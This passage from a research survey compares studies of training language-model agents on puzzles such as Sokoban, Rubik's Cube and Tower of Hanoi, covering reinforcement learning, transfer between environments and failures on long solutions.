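The scouts average 0.83 with DQN and 0.79 with PPO, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best untrained model, averages 0.60. Much of this lead comes from the cube, which accounts for three of the nine puzzle settings. The better scout beats Gemini on all three cubes, on 2048 and, by two points, on one-box Sokoban. Gemini beats both scouts on both kinds of FrozenLake, on Sudoku and on two-box Sokoban.

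Like the cube, 2048 is hard mainly for language models, at least in this version. A network with no knowledge of language, geometry or the rules learns the three-turn cube in ten minutes, so a large language model must lack something quite specific there that practice can supply. *SokoBench* (2026), a benchmark of Sokoban planning, reports that conventional recurrent networks trained on many Sokoban puzzles have reached state-of-the-art results, so the scouts' success is not a fluke of small boards.

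But this compares a specialist that has practised one game with a generalist that has not practised at all. A scout can't read instructions, and its input layer fits only one size of board. Small specialists also do well on text tasks. In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) trained language agents with under 50 million parameters from scratch. A 10-million-parameter agent reached 67.2% on a WebShop with 1,000 products, close to the 70% of its teacher, a Qwen2.5-7B already trained on the task. The small agent needs a large model's games to start from because random play almost never succeeds in a shop. In SCOUT, the teaching runs the other way, since the small network can learn to play on a 6×6 board without a teacher and the large model then copies it.

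Succeeding at a puzzle after training on it also differs from generalising to it. SCOUT's agents are tested on boards from the same generators as their training boards, and they have probably practised most positions of the three-turn cube. Their 0.90 there measures how well a model learned this cube. Gemini's 0.16 is closer to a measure of generalisation, because it reflects how far earlier training carries over to a puzzle the experimenters didn't train it on.

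### Comparing the two explanations

If models fail because they don't understand a puzzle's states and moves, teaching them what their moves do should make RL work, even when the example moves are bad. Chen and colleagues' method, SPA, trains models this way on their own mediocre play, and it worked on one-box Sokoban, FrozenLake and Sudoku. If the obstacle were instead the amount of trial and error needed, there would be no reason to expect this result, because SPA adds hardly any exploration.

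If the obstacle is how much trial and error agents need, good games from any source that can produce them easily should help, even if they don't include descriptions or predictions of states. SCOUT supports this, with large gains from moves alone that a strict version of the world-model explanation would not predict.

Wang, Ma and colleagues report that SPA did no better than RL alone on the cube. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.36, 0.22 and 0.11 at the three depths with SPA, against 0.34, 0.25 and 0.14 with RL alone. SPA was hardly better on two-box Sokoban (0.07 against 0.06). A model's own play on these puzzles may contain too few useful moves to learn from. However, they were testing SPA as a competing method, and they don't report how well the model had learned to predict the cube.

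Their comparison on the other puzzles is less informative. Their nine SPA scores for one-box Sokoban, slippery FrozenLake and Sudoku match Chen and colleagues' figures, rounded to two decimals, so they probably took them from that paper. Chen and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps instead of 200 and gave the 3-billion-parameter model a 6×6 FrozenLake. That could explain why plain RL appears to beat SPA by 0.74 to 0.41 with that model on FrozenLake.

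The one-turn cube results are hard to explain by the amount of trial and error needed. The puzzle has only 12 starting positions. If the team kept RAGEN's usual batch, Qwen2.5-3B played more than 2,000 games from each of them during RL, and even at its untrained success rate of 14% it would have won thousands of times. Its success rate still ended at only 34%. Perhaps the model failed to learn more from its wins because many came after a series of useless turns, which got credit along with the useful one.

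Knowing what moves do isn't enough either, at least for untrained models. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine vision-language models try out moves in an exact copy of the environment before committing to them. Average success over four tasks, including Sokoban and FrozenLake, fell for six of the nine. GPT-5's success rate on Sokoban rose from 0.06 to 0.14, but it used the copy on only 14% of the boards. The reported rates fit a test of 64 boards, which would make the gain about five puzzles. Models often repeated simulations without acting on them, and forcing them to simulate made results worse.

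The explanations conflict only as claims about which obstacle is the main one. An agent that can predict the effects of its moves needs fewer trials, and an agent with many good games to study can do without explicit predictions. Separating them requires varying the quality of the moves and the teaching of states independently, with the same model, limits and RL afterwards:

| Fine-tuning data | Without true next states | With true next states |
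|---|---|---|
| The model's own moves | No gain over RL alone (Chen and colleagues) | Large gain on three puzzles (SPA) |
| A strong player's moves | Large gain (SCOUT) | Neither group tested this |

If the main obstacle is understanding the puzzle, true next states should add a lot in the bottom row, especially on boards unlike the training boards. They should add little if the main obstacle is the amount of exploration needed.

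*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) comes closest to testing that row, though it uses pictures. It trains a model that can both read and draw images on two-box Sokoban. One version learns only the moves, while another also learns to draw the board after every move. On four-box puzzles, where the model saw the real board only once every five moves, the first version solved 2% and the second 40%. Replacing the second version's drawings with blank images cut its success to 1%, and replacing them with the true boards raised it to 43%. Both versions trained on the same games, so most of the gap came from learning to predict the board.

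That is strong evidence for the world-model side, but the test favours prediction because an agent that makes five moves without seeing the board must work out where the boxes have gone. SCOUT's agents see the true board after every move, and the study reports no score for its moves-only version in that setting. A direct test would show both versions the current board after every move, first with two boxes and then with four.

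The argument that trial and error takes too much compute needs a separate test that counts games instead of GPU-hours. If a scout limited to 25,600 games still beat a language model trained on the same number, the language model's problem would be that it learns too little from each game, and reducing the compute per game would not be enough to fix it.

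## Does skill learned in one environment carry over to another?

SPA and SCOUT produced agents that did well on the puzzles they had trained on. Other experiments test such agents on harder versions of the same puzzle, on different puzzles, or on text tasks such as WebShop. Agents usually keep part of their skill on harder versions but little of it on other puzzles. Results differ on whether puzzle training helps or hurts performance on text tasks.

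### Harder versions of the same puzzle

Chen and colleagues trained an agent with SPA on 6×6 Sokoban boards with one box and tested it on 10×10 boards with two. It solved 0.9% of the large boards in one attempt and 3.1% in at least one of eight. A baseline trained directly on the large boards solved 0.1% and 0.8%. The eight-attempt percentages fit a test of 256 boards, of which the agent solved eight and the baseline two. Chen and colleagues read this as generalisation to harder boards, but both agents failed almost completely, and the comparison mostly shows that RL makes little progress when it starts on boards this hard.

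Chen and colleagues had more success on FrozenLake, with a milder test. They fine-tuned a model on records from 4×4 grids and then trained it with RL on 6×6 grids. This agent learned faster and ended with a higher score than agents without the fine-tuning, but it scored lower than an agent fine-tuned on 6×6 records. Only its knowledge of what moves do had to carry over, because it still practised on the larger grid. Chen and colleagues point out that it also had training data that the agents it beat did not.

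*lmgame-Bench*, which mainly scores existing models on video games, also trained Qwen2.5-7B by RL on 6×6 one-box Sokoban. This raised the model's success on that task from 11.3% to 24.2%. On 8×8 boards its success rose from 5.9% to 9.0%, a gain of eight boards out of 256.

The best result of this kind is on Rubik's Cube. Wang, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with SCOUT on cubes scrambled with one, two or three turns, then tested each agent on cubes scrambled with more turns.

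| Turns in training | Tested on 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 2 | – | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.58 | 0.45 |

SCOUT's three-turn agent scored 0.90 on three-turn scrambles, so it kept about two thirds of its success at four turns and half at five.

Some of the deeper scrambles were probably no harder, though. On a 2×2 cube, turning the left face has the same result as turning the right face, except for the cube's orientation. That leaves only six distinct turns, and random turns often cancel out. If the program picks each turn independently, 46% of four-turn scrambles can be solved in two turns or fewer. The agent would have met such positions halfway through its training games. If it solved all of them, a score of 0.58 means it also solved about a fifth of the cubes that need four turns. A scout's games therefore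 did teach the model something that works on new positions, but less than the table suggests.

Text tasks show much stronger transfer from easy to hard. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, sorted the tasks of five environments into easy and hard by how often an untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved them. BabyAI is a grid world with written instructions, TextCraft involves crafting items in Minecraft, and SearchQA is question answering with a search engine. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's scores on the hard tasks, in percent.

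| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 10.6 | 75.3 | 84.5 |
| ALFWorld | 8.0 | 82.0 | 92.9 |
| BabyAI | 48.0 | 79.0 | 77.3 |
| TextCraft | 2.3 | 49.4 | 42.2 |
| SearchQA | 6.5 | 16.9 | 19.4 |

In BabyAI and TextCraft, training on easy tasks even prepared models for hard tasks better than training on hard tasks did. But a hard task here is one that an untrained model tends to fail. It need not have a larger board or a longer solution, so generalising from easy to hard tasks in this sense is easier than generalising from one Sokoban box to two.

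A more informative reward may help agents with harder levels. *CAST* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, Minesweeper and Rush Hour, a sliding puzzle in which vehicles block a car's way out. A solver computes N(s), the number of moves still needed from state s, and a move from s to s′ earns N(s) − N(s′). Suppose a Sokoban board needs four moves. A step in the wrong direction raises that to five and earns −1. If the next move pushes the box into a corner, the puzzle becomes unsolvable and the move earns −5, because five moves remained. RAGEN gives both moves the same reward.

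Large penalties could dominate training, so CAST passes each value through the function asinh, which turns −5 into −2.3 and −1 into −0.9. It then rescales the values and adds them to GRPO's usual score for the whole attempt. On all three games, the resulting agent did better than agents trained with GRPO or one of three related algorithms, on familiar levels and on harder ones held out of training.

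### From one puzzle to another

Chen and colleagues also tested their Sokoban agent on FrozenLake. It solved 15.9% of the grids in one attempt, compared with 17.2% for the untrained model, and both solved 49.2% in at least one of eight attempts. Training on Sokoban didn't help, even though the two games have the same four moves and the same kind of grid. It did little harm either, so the agent probably hadn't learned to head for every `O`, which is a target in Sokoban but a hole in FrozenLake.

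*lmgame-Bench* found more transfer, though it was uneven. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban and another on a small version of Tetris, then tested both on other tasks. These included Blocksworld, where the agent rearranges a stack of three blocks, GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and BIRD, which involves writing database queries. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Tetris |
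|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one kind of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two kinds | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld, in sentences | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, as a list of numbers | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, as a drawing in characters | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

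The puzzle is the same in all three Blocksworld rows, but Sokoban training helped only when the state was a list or a drawing, not when it was described in sentences. If the agent had become better at planning in general, its results on the version in sentences should have improved too. It seems instead to have carried over practice in reading symbols in a layout. Sokoban training did not help with the maths problems, and training on GSM8K alone helped little with the puzzles.

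Wang, Ma and colleagues trained a single Qwen2.5-3B on five puzzles one after another: Bandit, FrozenLake, Sokoban, Rubik's Cube and Sudoku. Its average score over nine settings rose from 0.19 to 0.37 with RL alone, and to 0.91 with SCOUT. Separate SCOUT agents, one per setting, average 0.90, so one model can hold all of these skills. The 0.91 isn't evidence of transfer from one puzzle to the next, because the model had already imitated scouts' games of all five puzzles before the sequence began. Later training erased very little of what the model had learned. The largest loss was on firm-ice FrozenLake, where its score fell from 0.93 to 0.89.

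Some intermediate scores may reflect transfer between puzzles. In the SCOUT run, the Sudoku score rose from 0.38 after imitation to 0.52 before any RL on Sudoku, and Wang, Ma and colleagues attribute the gain to training on Sokoban and Rubik's Cube. But RL on any puzzle gets the model to write out its reasoning again after imitation, and that alone may have raised the Sudoku score.

In the run with RL alone, Sokoban training raised the model's score on firm-ice FrozenLake from 0.22 to 0.51, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. Its final Sudoku score was 0.34, compared with 0.06 for a model trained only on Sudoku. But training on FrozenLake just before Sokoban had not improved the firm-ice score at all, although the same model reached 0.87 when it trained on that game from the start. These results are too erratic to be strong evidence for or against transfer.

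### Between puzzles and text tasks: the Meta study

Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) ran the most detailed test in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments and tested it in the others. The environments were WebShop, Sokoban, ALFWorld and SciWorld, the science laboratory that Ge and colleagues call ScienceWorld. Each run had 150 steps of GRPO, and the scores are averages over the last four saved versions of the model and over three runs.

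The original Llama scored close to zero on WebShop and SciWorld, so it had no skill there to lose. Liu, Guan and colleagues therefore used two other starting models. They trained the first with 20 steps of RL on WebShop, which raised its score there to 34.4%. They gave the second a round of supervised fine-tuning on expert games from SciWorld, mixed with a smaller number of the first model's own games in ALFWorld and WebShop.

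The study presents Sokoban as a list of coordinates, such as "Wall at (0, 0)", because Llama learned almost nothing from the usual grid of symbols. The study therefore tests whether practice at Sokoban's rules carries over, but not whether practice at reading grids does.

| Starting model | Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No further training | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | – |
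| First | ALFWorld | | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| First | WebShop | 10.8 | | 12.8 | – |
| First | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | | – |
| Second | No further training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Second | ALFWorld | | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Second | WebShop | 17.0 | | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Second | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | | 13.0 |
| Second | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | |

The blank cells are the training environments, where success rose by 20 to 61 points. Elsewhere, 16 of the 18 scores fell below the starting model's, and the other two rose by at most 1.5 points.

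Sokoban training mostly lowered scores in other environments less than the alternatives did. From the first starting model, it left ALFWorld at 20.5%, while WebShop training left it at 10.8%. But Sokoban training cut WebShop from 34.4% to 15.0%, as large a drop as ALFWorld training caused. Liu, Guan and colleagues write that Sokoban gives stronger generalisation to SciWorld than the more realistic ALFWorld does. The model scored 13.0% on SciWorld after Sokoban training and 10.0% after ALFWorld training, both below its 18.0% before training.

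The ranking score adds up a training environment's ranks on each test, so a lower total is better. With the second starting model, training on Sokoban ranks first on ALFWorld (tied with SciWorld) and second on WebShop and SciWorld, for a total of 5. Training on SciWorld gives a total of 3, WebShop 6 and ALFWorld 8. Ranks don't show the size of the differences. On the SciWorld test, Sokoban is 0.8 points behind first place, and ALFWorld is another 3 points behind Sokoban. Ranks also don't show whether training improved scores. SciWorld has the best possible total, although training on it lowered scores on all three other environments.

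Liu, Guan and colleagues explain the ranking by two properties of the environments. State information richness is the average number of characters in a state. Planning complexity is the second starting model's average episode length, with every failed episode counted as 50 steps.

| Environment | Characters per state | Episode length | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
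| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

The two environments with the best ranking scores are high or fairly high on both measures, while WebShop has short episodes and ALFWorld has short states. Four environments are a small sample for a theory with two factors, and Liu, Guan and colleagues call the evidence indicative.

Character count and episode length are also crude measures. The character count seems to cover the whole prompt. In the paper's Sokoban example, the positions of the walls, box, player and goal take up about 400 of roughly 3,000 characters, and much of the rest is rules and instructions that never change. Episode length mostly reflects how often the model fails. If it solves 14% of Sokoban boards, the other 86% contribute 43 of the 44.0 steps in the average episode, so an average solution takes about seven steps.

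Liu, Guan and colleagues doubled the Sokoban training to 300 steps to test whether Sokoban did less harm because the agent learned less from it. This brought the gain on Sokoban to 68 points, more than ALFWorld's 61. Most of the advantage remained, with WebShop at 36.9% and ALFWorld at 17.5% from the second starting model. SciWorld fell to 9.7%, slightly below its level after ALFWorld training.

**Added distraction.** The next experiment deliberately changed one of the two properties by inserting irrelevant sentences into the states in half of the training episodes: dusty or sticky objects in ALFWorld, advertisements in WebShop, and unreachable rubble beyond the walls in Sokoban. Of 15 scores in other environments, 11 rose, three fell and one stayed the same. The largest gains were on WebShop after Sokoban training (15.0% to 24.8%) and on ALFWorld after WebShop training (17.0% to 25.8%).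 This ALFWorld score was the only one of the 15 to end above that of its starting model (21.9%).

Liu, Guan and colleagues conclude that richer states cause better generalisation. Their experiment shows that distraction during training limits the damage, but it fits their theory less well. ALFWorld has the shortest states, so it should have benefited most. With both starting models, however, training on ALFWorld produced a smaller average gain than training on the better of the other two environments. The benefit may come from learning to ignore noise, however long the original states were.

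The second starting model, which had been warmed up by supervised fine-tuning, lost much less in the environments that the fine-tuning covered. Training on Sokoban lowered the first model's WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0%, but the second's only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The fine-tuning examples from ALFWorld and WebShop were the model's own games, both wins and losses, so this protection didn't require expert play. The fine-tuning did not include Sokoban, and there the effect reversed. Training on ALFWorld or WebShop left the first model's Sokoban score about the same, but lowered the second's from 14.1% to 9.8% and 9.0% respectively. Sokoban is the only environment that supports the claim that warm-up makes a model more likely to lose skills the warm-up leaves out.

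**Step-by-step reasoning.** In another experiment, the agents were trained and tested without writing any reasoning before they acted. Of 17 scores in other environments, 13 were lower than with reasoning, some drastically. After ALFWorld training, the second model solved 1.0% of WebShop tasks without reasoning and 30.5% with it. Three of the four scores that rose were on Sokoban, which small models may play better without reasoning first. In *lmgame-Bench*, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 21.1% of 6×6 boards without reasoning and 11.3% with it. Liu, Guan and colleagues give no scores for their starting models without reasoning, so some of the losses may come from the change of prompt rather than the training.

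### Why other studies report gains

In the *lmgame-Bench* experiment, WebShop success rose from 7.0% to 19.1% after Sokoban training and to 13.4% after Tetris training when agents had to write their reasoning between special markers. Without the markers, the untrained model scored 37.9% and the best Sokoban agent scored 43.8%, a difference of 15 requests out of 256. The marker format badly hurt the untrained model's score, and the Sokoban agent had practised the format for up to 200 training steps, so much of the gain from 7.0% to 19.1% probably came from getting used to the format.

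*lmgame-Bench* also started with an untrained model that did poorly at WebShop, while the Meta study started with one that had just improved from near zero to 34.4%. Sokoban training cut that score to 15.0%, which was still far better than the original Llama's. So puzzle training could give an untrained model some useful general habits and also weaken a specialised skill. This doesn't explain every result, because Sokoban training also lowered the first starting model's ALFWorld score from 25.8% to 20.5%, even though that model had no training on ALFWorld.

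Other differences made a gain more likely in *lmgame-Bench*. It trained on the symbol grid and reported the better of two saved versions of the model, chosen by score on the training game. Meta's team used coordinates and averaged results over several versions and runs.

Two studies from 2026 address the disagreement but don't settle it. CAST reports that its agent transfers to ALFWorld and WebShop without training on either. Like *lmgame-Bench*, it starts from a model with no earlier RL on the text tasks, which is when a gain is most likely.

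Xi and colleagues ran the larger comparison, with five environments and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They also started from untrained models. After training in one environment, the models improved on 28 of 40 scores in the others. The average change across the four other environments ranged from −3.2 to +6.7 points, while scores in the training environment rose by 15 to 79 points.

They did not include Sokoban, and the closest environment to a puzzle in their set is BabyAI. Training on it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4% but cut the 7-billion-parameter model's from 28.6% to 10.3%. On ALFWorld, the smaller model fell from 13.2% to 4.5% and the larger one rose slightly. If the effect can reverse between two sizes of the same model, neither *lmgame-Bench*, with one Qwen model, nor the Meta study, with one Llama model, can show what puzzle training does in general.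 A better test would train several models on the same Sokoban notation, starting with both an untrained and an already trained version of each, and score them on WebShop with and without written reasoning.

### Training in many environments

Most of these experiments train an agent in a single environment, which may be the wrong way to build general skill. Xi and colleagues found that agents trained in several environments in sequence improved in the later ones and forgot little of the earlier ones. They also found that training on a mix of environments gave the best overall balance.

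*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model write its own environments. As designer, the model writes a small game or task as a Python program, together with a hint. As agent, it plays the game with and without the hint. The designer's reward is the difference between the two results, so a game that the agent wins 90% of the time with the hint and 40% without it gives a reward of 0.5. The designer gets no reward for impossible or trivial games, because the hint makes no difference to the result. It therefore learns to write games just beyond what the agent can do alone, and the games get harder as the agent improves.

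Training a 30-billion-parameter model on the designer's games beat the best training on fixed environments by an average of 5.3 points on eight benchmarks of maths, science, code and reasoning, none of which were in the training. When the designer wrote tool-use tasks instead, the model gained 5.7 and 13.9 points on two tests of tool use. In *lmgame-Bench*, training on Sokoban alone did not improve maths, so the variety of the games may explain the difference. It could also be explained by the much larger model, or by knowledge the agent picks up from the games, which the designer bases on documents sampled from a large text collection.

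## What happens when the puzzles need longer solutions?

SCOUT's cube agents and SPA's Sokoban agent both did much worse on harder versions of the puzzles they had trained on. Part of any such fall is simple arithmetic. If a player makes a fatal mistake at each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each step has a 1% chance of error (p = 0.01), a 25-step plan succeeds 78% of the time and a 100-step plan 37% of the time. Sudoku gets harder with size in the same way. At the same error rate per cell, a player correctly fills six empty cells of a 4×4 grid 94% of the time and 54 empty cells of a 9×9 grid 58% of the time.

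The formula assumes that no mistake can be repaired and that p stays the same however long the puzzle is. The first assumption is wrong for an agent that sees the board after each move, since it can often notice a mistake and undo it. The second may be wrong too. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested twelve models on puzzles about rearranging items with a fixed set of operations. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed ten operations and 34% of those that needed thirty. If the error rate were constant, it would have solved 0.78³, or 47%, of the longer puzzles. In the paper's fitted curve, the error rate starts at about 2% and grows by 0.1 percentage points with each step, which reproduces both scores.

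Guo and colleagues attribute the models' failures on longer puzzles to how they spread their attention over a growing text, and argue that the limit is architectural. The twelve models fell below 50% success at 19 to 31 steps, and fine-tuning on the shortest solutions raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. But they estimate that the spread of attention they measured explains about 11% of the rise in errors. Longer puzzles also have more sequences to search through, which could make each step harder to choose.

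### Corridors: planning or counting?

*SokoBench*, published in January 2026, reduces Sokoban to almost nothing but length. Every puzzle is a corridor one cell wide, with the player (`@`) at one end, the target (`.`) at the other and a box (`$`) in between:

```
##########
#@  $   .#
##########
```

The solution is Right, six times. The position of the box makes no difference, so the answer depends only on the corridor's length. The corridors are 5 to 100 cells long, in steps of five, and each comes in four orientations, making 80 maps. The team tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-oss 120B and a GPT-5 model, which is listed as GPT-5 in the set-up and GPT-5-mini in the results. Each model saw one worked example and wrote its full solution in one reply, with a cap of 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer together. It had eight attempts at each map, and an attempt counted only if it matched the correct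 sequence exactly.

All three models did well on short corridors, did worse once the solution passed about 25 moves, and almost always failed on the longest corridors. The team explains this decline with the formula above, taking p as the chance of miscounting at each cell. The formula doesn't account for the peak in GPT-5-mini's accuracy at 50 cells, which the team tentatively attributes to memorisation, or for some improvement by DeepSeek R1 in the middle of the range.

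The token cap was probably not the main obstacle. Each extra cell added only 30 to 51 tokens to a correct reply, depending on the model, so lengthening a corridor from 5 cells to 100 should add fewer than 5,000 tokens. Models often hit the cap on long corridors, but mostly because they had started repeating an action or piece of reasoning.

A corridor requires no real planning because it offers no real choice between moves. An agent that saw the board after every move could solve all 80 maps by repeating the same move until the game ended. A model that writes one Right too many fails the exact match, even though the box would already be on its target in a real game. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether a model can count the cells in a long row of identical characters. The team also names counting as the main source of error.

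Its experiment with planning tools supports this reading. GPT-5-mini only had to describe each map in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, because the team supplied the rules of Sokoban in the same language. A conventional planner then computed the solution, and the model could revise its description if the planner reported an error. Three other models, including DeepSeek R1, used the tools too unreliably to test.

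With the planner, accuracy fell more slowly as corridors grew, and the peak at 50 cells disappeared, but the overall gain was modest. Only 7 of the 320 runs had syntax errors. More often, the puzzle description was well formed but gave the wrong corridor length, so the planner solved the wrong puzzle. Even with the planner, GPT-5-mini did much worse on vertical corridors than on horizontal ones. The team suspects that the many line breaks in a vertical map are the cause. A limit on planning ahead should not depend on the corridor's direction, and a planner should remove it.

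The team suggests that the results point to inherent architectural limits, but the evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that these models misjudge the length of long, uniform maps. The team treats the corridors mainly as a sanity check and plans versions with obstacles, branches and dead ends.

### Rubik's Cube, one turn at a time

Solving a Rubik's Cube does require choices. *Cube Bench* (Anand and Shareghi, 2025) tested seven vision-language models on the standard 3×3 cube. (*CubeBench*, without the space, is a different benchmark.) A solver computes how many turns each cube is from solved, so the test can score every turn. The benchmark covers five skills: reading the cube's faces; choosing the best of four turns; predicting whether a turn will help; carrying out a series of turns and recovering from mistakes; and revising an answer on reflection.

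The table gives scores in percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only commercial model, and two of the six open ones.

| Test | Guessing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GLM-4.5V | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the front face exactly, 3 turns from solved | about 0 | 84 | 96 | 19 |
| Picks the best of four turns, 1 turn from solved | 25 | 96 | 31 | 28 |
| Predicts a turn's effect, 1 turn from solved | 33 | 79 | 36 | 32 |
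| Predicts a turn's effect, 3 turns from solved | 33 | 62 | 29 | 41 |
| Stays on a shortest path, 1 turn from solved | 25 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Stays on a shortest path, deepest scrambles | – | 10 | 9 | 7.5 |

GLM-4.5V read the cube better than Gemini did but chose turns only slightly better than random guessing would, so being able to see a puzzle's state is not enough to choose good moves.

The last two rows come from a test in which the model plays turn by turn. The game stops at the first turn that fails to bring the cube closer to solved, and every remaining turn counts as wrong. One mistake therefore also lowers the score for later turns, but this alone can't explain Gemini's fall from 90% to 10%. A model with a 90% chance of choosing correctly at each turn would still score 74% on cubes five turns from solved. Gemini must have chosen correctly less often on cubes further from solved,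 as its falling accuracy at predicting the effect of a turn also suggests.

Models rarely recovered from mistakes. Anand and Shareghi gave each model six more turns after its first mistake on a cube that began three turns from solved. The open models then solved between 0% and 8% of the cubes. Gemini solved 40%, but the reported margin of error runs from 12% to 77%, which corresponds to two successes in five games. No model solved a cube on its first turn after a mistake, but a mistake usually leaves the cube more than one turn from solved. With reflection, the three Qwen models gained 11 to 14 points at choosing the best turn, while GLM-4.5V lost 15 because it abandoned two thirds of its correct answers.

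### Nine kinds of puzzle at rising difficulty

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at five or more levels of difficulty. The puzzles included full-size Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, and Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models wrote complete solutions without tools, and a program checked every step.

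Average success fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of all tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, while nearly half of Kimi K2 Thinking's attempts produced no complete answer. No model reached the highest level on every puzzle. Only GPT-5 Pro solved the logic formulas up to level 6, only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the cube at level 6, and only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4 of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs. If each model had one limit on the length of its plans, its ranking should have been more consistent across puzzles. However, the study seems to record a single outcome for each model, puzzle and level, so some of these differences may be luck.

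All six models solved the first three cube levels, which seems surprising because even Gemini 2.5 Pro solved less than a third of Wang, Ma and colleagues' smaller cubes after one scrambling turn. This is probably because the input in this study is the list of scrambling turns. A model can undo "R U F'" by reversing the list and inverting each turn, which gives "F U' R'", without knowing what a cube looks like. Long scrambles then test whether it can reverse a long list accurately.

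Sudoku was the hardest of the nine puzzles. Only Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro solved the easiest level of the 9×9 version, and no model solved a harder level. Models that solve nearly every 4×4 grid can still fail on the standard size. The larger grid has more cells to fill, and each digit constrains many more cells, so one early mistake leads to more errors later.

*Sudoku-Bench* (2025) is harder still. Its 100 Sudoku variants have extra rules and were chosen because solving them takes an unusual insight as well as careful elimination. The paper describes the benchmark as a striking challenge for the leading models of spring 2025. Those models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. The dataset also includes thousands of hours of transcripts and recorded moves from *Cracking the Cryptic*, a YouTube channel whose hosts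 solve such puzzles aloud.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A public argument about failures on long puzzles began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- Tower of Hanoi, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks.
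- Checker Jumping, which swaps two rows of n checkers in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing, in which n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there.
- Blocks World, which rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues found that accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size for every model, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Near that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. When the prompt included the solution method for Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that the models fail to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

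In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests for the failures. Long move lists risk exceeding the output limit, and models sometimes stop early and say so. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though the test had few trials.

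The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues later limited their analysis to puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They point out that their models had mostly failed from three pairs upward, and three pairs need only 11 crossings. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable versions only. The model easily solved three pairs with a two-person boat, and it solved 100 pairs with a four-person boat, which takes about 200 crossings. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

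The solution to the 100-pair puzzle is long but repetitive. Two pairs can row over, one pair can row back, and these trips repeat until everyone has crossed. With five pairs and a boat for three, few crossings are safe at each point, and a solver has to find them. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles, as Lawsen also argues.

Output limits don't explain the failures on Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so the 255 moves for eight disks would take about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the output limit. Lawsen acknowledges that the models fail well before the limit and argues that they choose to stop, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks came at around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for puzzles of up to eight disks,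 and no answer reached that limit.

Two further tests support the same conclusion. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, continuing from the position it had reached, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble from four disks onwards and often went back and forth endlessly. The second test removed a possible source of error. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, which could cause occasional mistakes in a long list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues removed this randomness from DeepSeek-R1, and it failed at slightly fewer disks. With eight disks, the model solved 18.2% of attempts with randomness but had already collapsed without it.

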